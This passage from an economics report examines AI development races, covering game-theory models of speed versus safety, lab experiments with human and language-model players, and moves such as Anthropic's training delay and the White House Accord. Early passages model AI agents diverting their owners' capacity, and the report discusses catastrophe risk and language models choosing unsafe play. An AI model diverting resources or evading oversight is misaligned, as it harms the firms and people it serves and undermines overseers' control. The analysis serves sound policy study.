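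Firms in the basic model also install too much AI. Each owner takes into account the losses an accident would cause, but treats its probability as fixed because one firm's capacity hardly affects it. When all firms expand, however, they make an accident more likely. Miller's second argument is the same, except that it assumes AGI arrives overnight. The expansion also pushes up wages, which weakens the discipline on agents. In a numerical example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people.

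The result can reverse when there are two industries. If AI helps to make more consumer devices, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so agents in software firms have more reason to do useful work. In Pinter's example, a small charge on AI capacity in the software industry makes people better off, while the same charge in the device industry makes them worse off. A regulator who wanted to tax computing would need to know which industry was using it.

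In the one-industry model, moving a little spending from capacity to checking the agents' work improves welfare. Anthropic made a broadly similar move in November, when Amodei said it was transferring more than 100 employees from building models to security, alignment and related work. An analyst can ask any developer how it divides its spending between capacity and checking.

Nobody has measured the numbers the model needs, so Pinter asked four AI models to estimate them. Their central estimates imply that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of an accident in a year. At those values, prices work fairly well. But two of their 36 scenarios imply accident probabilities of about 68% and 83%. The basic model also assumes that every agent acts alone. If one provider controlled the agents of many firms, diversion could rise or fall, which matters in a market where a few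 developers supply most of the best AI models.

### What prices reveal about expectations of AGI

A high share price shows that investors expect large profits if money still matters. It doesn't show whether they expect AGI or merely very useful software, and it is weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a share and a government bond will each pay $100 in a year unless the world ends. At an interest rate of 5%, both cost about $95. If investors come to believe there is a 2% chance that the world will end, both prices fall to about $93. The share still costs the same as the bond, but the interest rate has risen to about 7%.

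In Pinter's model, neither the size nor the probability of an accident affects the price of a claim on a given dividend. An accident shrinks dividends, but it also makes people poorer, so they value each remaining dollar more. Under his assumptions about people's preferences, the two effects cancel exactly.

Share price movements are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% on the morning of November 30, when it announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Investors may have approved of the caution. They may also have been reacting to Amodei's call for rules that would bind rivals, or to unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Nolan reports had spread over the weekend.

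Interest rates looked more promising as a signal. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argued that people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates in either case. Since 30- to 50-year interest rates were low after inflation, either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the market was badly wrong.

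Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), looked at American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under a simple version of the theory, this means investors expected less growth or saw less risk of an extreme outcome after the releases. Lower expected growth would be an odd response to better AI, so the simple theory may be wrong.

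Later work supports that suspicion. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models an economy with different kinds of investor. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, while the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Wachter and Wachter infer the size of an AI boom from what companies are investing, and find that safe rates would rise by only about half a percentage point. So low bond yields don't prove that investors have dismissed AGI.

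Investment is a more direct sign of what companies believe. The five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on AI economics, reports a projection of $1.09 trillion for 2027. If that spending is rational, the companies must expect AI to become far more productive. But they might also spend this much because they fear losing to a rival, in which case the figures overstate what they expect AI to earn.

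## Estimate how much the prize speeds up development

A catastrophe would destroy the developer's own business, so a developer might hold back a dangerous project even if its investors don't. Whether it does depends partly on the prize for developing AGI first. Suppose a developer could spend one more month on safety. Its income would arrive a month later, and its rivals might overtake it. The developer alone would bear these losses, but it would get only part of the benefit, because the added safety would protect everyone. It will therefore refuse some delays that would leave developers better off as a group, and a larger prize makes it refuse more of them.

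### How rivals and information reduce caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

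Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e stands for "enmity", but for a company it can represent the prize, because it measures how much worse losing is than winning. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only added ε to the danger. The gain and the loss balance at:

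```
s = μ / (e × n)      (or s = 1, if this comes to more than 1)
```

More teams or a bigger prize therefore mean less safety. This table applies the paper's formulas to a case in which μ is 2, and shows the chance of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
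| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when they need to take risks. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to make up for it. If all capabilities are public, the leader also cuts its precautions, and it cuts them more the closer the runner-up is. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

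Extra teams can occasionally lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Teams in this model choose their precautions once and can't react to each other afterwards. The model also doesn't include calendar time, so it can't be used to estimate how many months a prize saves.

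### How research spending affects the arrival date

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also models the timing of development. In its model, three developers go through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research always gets 5%. The developer chooses a fixed share for capability research, and customers get the rest.

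At full speed, a developer spends 50% of its computing on capability research and finishes in 18 months. With a different share x, it finishes after T months:

```
T = (1/γ) × ln[ 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γ × T₀) − 1) ]
```

Here x₀ is the full-speed share of 50%, T₀ is 18 months, and e is the usual mathematical constant. Gan sets ε at 0.5, so quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of research. He also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the pace it supports doubles every year, and γ is the corresponding monthly growth rate.

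Suppose a developer halves its research share to 25%. Eighteen months is one and a half doublings, so e^(γ × T₀) is 2.83, and subtracting 1 leaves 1.83. Halving the share multiplies this by the square root of 2, which gives 2.59. Adding the 1 back gives 3.59, and growth by that factor takes 1.84 doublings, or 22.1 months.

Halving research computing therefore delays arrival by only about four months. The developer loses the least productive half, and because it moves more slowly, it has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

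### Why developers hurry

Slower progress leaves more time for safety research. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risk over the whole period, and defines the "value of a month" as the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. At the racing pace, this value is 8.3%. If all three developers took an extra month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

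Developers accept a delay only if the value of a month exceeds a hurdle:

```
Under a common rule:   r
When racing:           N × r  +  κ × (N − 1) × π
```

N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. π is the prize's share of the industry's value at the end of the period. Gan sets this share at half. κ measures how much an early arrival improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. At Gan's value of 0.075, a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

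A common rule sets the same research share for every developer, at the level that maximises their combined value. A month's delay then reduces value by only 0.25%, through discounting, because the developers' relative positions don't change.

A racing developer has two further reasons to hurry. The first is the hazard externality, the part of the risk from its speed that falls on others. If one of three developers slows down alone, it achieves only a third of the safety gain that all three would achieve together, and its rivals benefit as much as it does. This adds 0.50% to the hurdle. The second is the contest for the prize, which adds 7.5% because a developer that waits improves its rivals' odds of winning. Together they raise the hurdle to 8.3%, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

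| Case | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

(The 37 months comes from putting Gan's research share into his arrival formula.)

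### How much of the danger comes from the contest

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If we remove the contest first, the chance falls from 75% to 12%, so the contest seems to account for 91% of the reduction. If we remove the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the reduction.

The order matters because the two forces multiply. The contest alone makes a month of speed worth 2.5% to a developer. But a developer that counts only a third of the danger will speed up until the danger is three times its private gain, which raises the 2.5% to 7.5%. Neither order is more correct than the other, and Gan averages the two.

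He also repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed:

| Result | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the hazard externality explains more of the gap than the contest does. A common rule would also allow more research, using 0.72% of computing, and the takeoff period would last about 48 months by Gan's formula instead of 69. The difference between 18 and 69 months therefore depends on a very high estimate of the danger.

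### More developers, shared findings and one developer's restraint

Each developer races harder when it has more competitors. With two developers, each puts 11% of its computing into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, each puts in the maximum of 95%, and the chance is 81%. These figures assume that adding a developer doesn't by itself make the industry more dangerous. If each new developer does add danger of its own, each one's research share can fall as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

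Sharing research findings could slow the race to the pace of the common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and any developer's research would speed up all of them equally. Each would then weigh the whole danger against its own gain. Releasing an open-weight model isn't enough, because the developer can keep its methods private and publish the model months after building it. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings.

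One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which achieves about 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Rivals slow down only under some assumptions about the prize. If the prize is small compared with the rest of their business, they may speed up when one developer slows down slightly.

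Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. The Accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race.

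It could still reduce the danger by making developers spend more on safety. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But developers would offset part of the gain by raising capability research to 75% of their computing. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the chance would be about 4%. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

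### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. We can use the model to estimate how much slower the same developers would go under a common rule if the inputs were right, but not to show that competition makes AI arrive in 18 months.

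The inputs can also vary only within limits. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength makes developers choose the 50% share. The median forecasts Gan cites range from 9 to 18 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the contest contributes nothing, because discounting and the hazard externality are enough to make developers race that fast. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan assumes a full-speed takeoff and the surveys don't, so his figure should be higher than theirs, but it need not be near 75%.

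Gan's discount rate is 3% a year, while Peterson's main case assumes that investors want 15%. At 15%, discounting and the hazard externality would account for about 3.5 points of the 8.3% hurdle, and the contest would account for 4.8. The contest would still be the largest part, but it would matter less than in Gan's version.

Developers in the model also earn nothing from customers during development. A real developer that cut its research to 0.06% would have much more computing to sell, but it might lose customers to any company that ignored the rule.

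### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger may have no effect on the decision to deploy AGI. Two players are close to finishing, and the first to deploy becomes the leader. Their expected payoffs are:

```
Leader:     (1 − S) × p × V  −  (1 − p) × D  −  I
Follower:   S × p × V        −  (1 − p) × D
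```

V is the value of AGI, and p is the probability that it is safe. I is the leader's cost of deploying it, S is the follower's share of the value, and D is each player's loss from a catastrophe. A player deploys if leading has a higher payoff than following. Both payoffs include (1 − p) × D, so it cancels out, and the player deploys whenever V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S) × p].

As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth $400 billion and has an 80% chance of being safe. Deploying it costs $100 billion, a catastrophe would cost each player $2 trillion, and the follower gets no share of the value. The leader can expect to lose $180 billion, but the follower can expect to lose $400 billion, because it faces the same danger without a chance of the prize. Each player therefore tries to deploy first, even though it expects to lose money by doing so.

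| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Players deploy if AGI is worth more than | The leader expects a profit above | The two players together expect a profit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | $125 billion | $625 billion | $1,125 billion |
| $4 trillion | $125 billion | $1,125 billion | $2,125 billion |

Doubling the harm from a catastrophe doesn't change when the players deploy. It only widens the range in which they deploy at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region". For the same reason, Tan expects that a smaller AI disaster wouldn't slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

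The danger can even speed players up if each believes its own AI is safer. Suppose a player thinks its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%. Letting the rival go first then raises the chance of losing $2 trillion from 20% to 30%, which adds $200 billion to the player's expected loss. That is more than the $100 billion cost of deploying, so the player would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value.

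### Liability and prize-sharing that would end Tan's race

A penalty that only the leader pays doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that if the leader's extra liability for a catastrophe was at least 2D, players would wait until deployment was worthwhile for both together. In the example, 2D is $4 trillion, more than twice Anthropic's first-day value. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral for the end of the world, but a smaller liability would still raise the value at which players deploy. The penalty could also work fully for disasters that a company can afford to pay for.

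In Tan's formula, the leader pays only if its AI turns out to be unsafe. Under Tan's practical proposal, the leader would deposit money beforehand and lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Because that penalty is certain, instead of having a 20% chance, $800 billion would have the same effect in this example as the formula's larger penalty. Neither sum covers harm to the public, because Tan counts only the two players' losses.

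Sharing the prize can also end the race. The follower's share must be at least:

```
S* = (1 − p) × D / [ I + 2 × (1 − p) × D ]
```

In the example this share is 44%, and it approaches 50% as the harm from a catastrophe grows. With equal shares, nobody gains by going first. Tan suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause, but the formula applies only if the money goes to the losing rival. A clause that paid it to charity would weaken the race much less.

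### Why another model finds that danger encourages restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its basic model, two countries each choose once, at the same time, between normal and accelerated development. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and acceleration makes it more dangerous. Both are likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. If the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

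The models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether restraint reduces the danger. In Tan's model, a player that waits faces the same danger, because its rival deploys instead. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that chooses normal development can make the resulting AGI safer. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since their countries choose before the race begins, while his players are already racing and each expects the other to deploy.

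We can connect the two by supposing, in Tan's example, that one player's restraint might stop both from deploying. Deploying first still has an expected loss of $180 billion. Waiting has an expected loss of $400 billion if the rival goes ahead, but costs nothing if neither deploys. Waiting is better if it has more than a 55% chance of stopping the rival. If a catastrophe would cost each player $4 trillion, a chance of about 28% is enough. So the size of the catastrophe does deter players when their restraint might prevent it. Miller's investors faced the same question when they considered refusing to fund a dangerous company.

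### When developers can agree to slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. A catastrophe is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means moving no faster than safety research.

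The outcome depends on λ, the danger from racing, and on how capability affects profit. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

| Danger from racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both firms would prefer pacing, but each will still race if it expects the other to race regardless of its own choice. The gap between the limits is (1 − g) × β, so expectations matter over a wider range of danger levels when a rival's progress does more harm to a firm's profits.

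Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes pacing easier. But pacing may be impossible if the firms are already far ahead of safety research, because they would have to give up growth for a long time while still in danger. The leader might then prefer to keep racing.

Hidden capabilities make an agreement to slow down harder to keep. If a firm can use a new model only in-house for some time before its rival learns how capable it is, the firm can secretly speed up and build a lead, which it keeps even if the rival then starts racing too. When the danger is between the two limits, and can never rise above the upper one, pacing lasts only if the rival finds out soon enough. A developer that keeps its strongest model secret for commercial reasons can therefore weaken the agreement, even if it intends to comply. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track the firms'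 unreleased models.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, but the teams in their model couldn't respond to what they saw. Firms that can see each other's progress and respond to it can punish each other for speeding up. Tan expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race, when it shows that nobody is close to deploying. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a player that sees its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

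### Whether fewer developers would be safer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes an industry with a fixed pool of resources that firms can use for either speed or safety. If more firms share the pool, they use more of it for speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her policy school's website, that this is because they face the danger whether or not they race, which is the same reason Miller gives for investors.

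This result gives a regulator a reason to allow mergers, but they could do a lot of harm, since a single seller would probably charge more for AI and slow its adoption. Limiting computing power isn't always safer, because in a market with few firms, extra resources can let them spend more on safety as well as speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more optimistic than Gan about one firm's restraint. In their model, rivals slow down if a firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down after a large cut, but not by much. A developer that says its own caution will make others cautious should therefore give evidence of how its particular rivals would respond.

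### Assumptions to check before using a race model

How much the prize speeds up development depends on its size. If Gan's prize is a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, racing developers put about 8% of their computing into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If it is three quarters, they put in the maximum of 95%. The prize is only what the winner earns beyond what it would have earned by arriving later, not the whole value of AGI. On Gan's numbers, a three-month lead over two equal rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to only 39%. An estimate of a huge prize therefore needs a reason why customers couldn't switch to the next developer a few months later.

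The number of rivals should include only developers that could plausibly build artificial general intelligence at about the same time. A company that copies the leader's model six months later can reduce the prize without seriously competing for it. Foreign developers may count as rivals too, and a domestic rule wouldn't bind them. An analyst should check whether a new rival adds to the total computing power and danger, as in one version of Gan's model, or shares a fixed pool with the others.

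Shared risk involves separate assumptions about how likely a catastrophe is and whether one developer's restraint would make it less likely. The risk cancels out in Tan's model only if restraint makes no difference at all and the catastrophe hurts both players equally. A developer that would face lawsuits and lose its customers after a serious but survivable accident has a private reason for caution, which doesn't cancel out.

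The visibility of a developer's progress depends on how long it could use a much stronger model before its rivals found out, and what those rivals could do about it by then. Release dates are a poor guide because developers often use models in-house for months before releasing them. If a company says it must speed up because a rival is close, its board members should ask how it knows the rival is close.

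## Compare the race models with how people and companies behave

The race models assume that developers precisely weigh the prize against the danger. People in laboratory races respond to danger much less precisely. Companies are harder to study, because outsiders can see what a developer does but not what it would have done without rivals.

### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of people to act as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development at the same time as the other, then they saw each other's choices. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. If both chose safe, each earned 1 token, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player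 earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 tokens, and players who are level split them. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser keeps their small earnings and faces no setback.

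This table works out from the rules what a player can expect to earn in a nine-round race:

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

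A player can beat a rival who never takes risks by choosing unsafe in just one round, which brings only a 10% chance of a setback even in the riskiest group. But in the 60% and 90% groups, two players who always choose unsafe earn much less than two who never do.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online. Of these, 340 finished, and the analysis covered 338. After the first round, participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who accepted riskier gambles in a separate task would play differently from others. The data supported neither prediction.

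Even the difference between 64% and 56% is uncertain. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once they accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers also built a model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. With its standard settings, it predicted unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time in the three groups. It came closer to the real results only when they assumed players mostly ignored differences in earnings. Formal models of AI races may likewise exaggerate how much a change in danger or liability would affect behaviour.

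People seemed to respond more to their rivals. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise an even chance to about 70%. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed. The effect was smaller in a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that analysis, it fell slightly short of statistical significance for players who had just chosen safe themselves.

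The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is even weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe more often mainly when both players had just chosen safe, and this result was barely statistically significant. In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe.

### What a game for £2 can show about a company

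The 100-token prize was worth £2, and nobody could win more than £5 on top of a fixed £2 payment. The experiment shows that a race can lead people to take risks more than half the time even when they have no ideology, investors or grudge against the other player. We can't infer from this how often a company would do the same, because a company has lawyers, employees who may object, and months to decide, and a serious accident could ruin it.

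The danger in the game also differs from the one most race theorists worry about. A setback hurts only the winner, so players don't have to consider harm to rivals or the public. This is closer to Tan's proposal for a penalty that would fall only on the leader. The game gives some reason to doubt that raising such a penalty from large to very large would change much, though people might take the risk more seriously if they could lose their savings.

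### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on both studies, so this one is not independent of the first. The researchers recorded 60 sequences of play from each model and compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
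|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it played differently. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people would do next, but a poor predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano would do. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10%, and almost never when it was 90%. This fits the earnings table, since two identical players do slightly better by always choosing unsafe at 10% and much better by always choosing safe at 90%.

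The rates depend heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told a model that the executive it represented was very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, it chose unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. Some models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time.

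They also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two of the OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither became steadily less careful with more rivals, as Gan's model would predict. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the races did not isolate the effect of more rivals. A company that lets AI agents make competitive decisions could learn from such experiments, but the results are weak evidence of how its managers would behave.

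### Anthropic's delay of its next training run

Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents this as one of several steps the company has taken voluntarily. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

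At Anthropic's October run rate, six weeks of revenue is about $9 billion. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10% (an invented figure) and its launch slips by the full six weeks, the delay costs about $0.9 billion. The cost could be lower, because Anthropic can use the computing power for something else in the meantime.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project used its model to estimate that the delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic is continuing its research during the delay, so it can start the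 later run with better methods. If the estimate is right, Anthropic may have given up six weeks of sales of one model but only a few days of its technical lead.

The delay didn't depend on rivals doing the same. But a purely commercial company might also have delayed, because stolen parameters would give a competitor the whole model and customers prefer a model that does what they ask. Anthropic was also under pressure from critics. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer.

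A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the original schedule. But a normal gap between training runs is less likely to explain why Anthropic moved staff. Before the latest transfer of more than 100 people, it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from the teams that train and run its models.

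### The 14-day wait and the pause on releases

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research costs it some speed, but customers don't have to notice it. Lifland gives median estimates of the delay from this wait, and from the longer one that Amodei wants the law to require of every leading developer:

| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
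|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row applies the rule to every small improvement in a model, which is a generous assumption. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe could require many years of slower development. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even with six more generations of Claude, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

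Amodei's proposed law would impose a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic chose for itself. The difference is in the direction the race models predict, since a developer loses less by waiting when its rivals have to wait too. But it doesn't measure the size of the effect, because Anthropic described its own wait as a first step and may lengthen it.

The pause on general releases has the most direct cost, because Anthropic can't sell its newest models widely until the pause ends. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company wants its safety and security measures to keep up with development. Anthropic made this decision on its own, but the cost depends on what its rivals do. If none of them launches a better model, most customers will probably keep buying the existing Claude models. The pause also has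 commercial benefits, since rivals can't distil a model they can't use and Anthropic saves the computing needed to serve it. Anthropic's motives will be clearer if a rival takes its customers before the safeguards are ready.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that sets it back in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

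Caution can be sincere even when it benefits a company commercially, and Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy relies on that benefit. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. If he is right, competition for staff can push developers towards caution while competition for customers pushes them away from it. But Amodei benefits from being believed, and his account doesn't show that the other companies changed what they did.

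### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

On November 30, the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

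OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This can make a model much better at programming, for instance, without making it better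 at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

The limits take effect only if other developers accept the proposal, so OpenAI gives up nothing until then. The proposal could also help OpenAI commercially, because a limit holds back whoever is ahead, and customers had received OpenAI's latest model poorly. Similarly, a developer that wanted to avoid limits could keep objecting to how others measure capability. Kaplan's decision to publish figures is some evidence against that motive. Stronger evidence would be either company agreeing to a limit that its own next model was about to reach.

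### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, has clearer obligations. In December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

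Salaries and audit fees are tiny compared with what these companies spend on computing. A company could lose more if an auditor finds a serious problem and it delays a model to fix it. Because all six companies made the same promise, none of them falls behind the other five by keeping it. The promise does not bind developers in China.

A commercial motive would be enough to explain why the companies signed. They gain the government's goodwill, and a voluntary agreement may make stricter laws seem less necessary. In early 2027, an analyst could ask each company who receives the auditor's report and whether the auditor has ever caused the company to change a release date.

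### Cases of hurried testing

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's success. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reported that staff had urged the company not to launch Bard, and that the head of AI governance had overruled a risk evaluation that found it wasn't ready. She responded that she had passed the concerns to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

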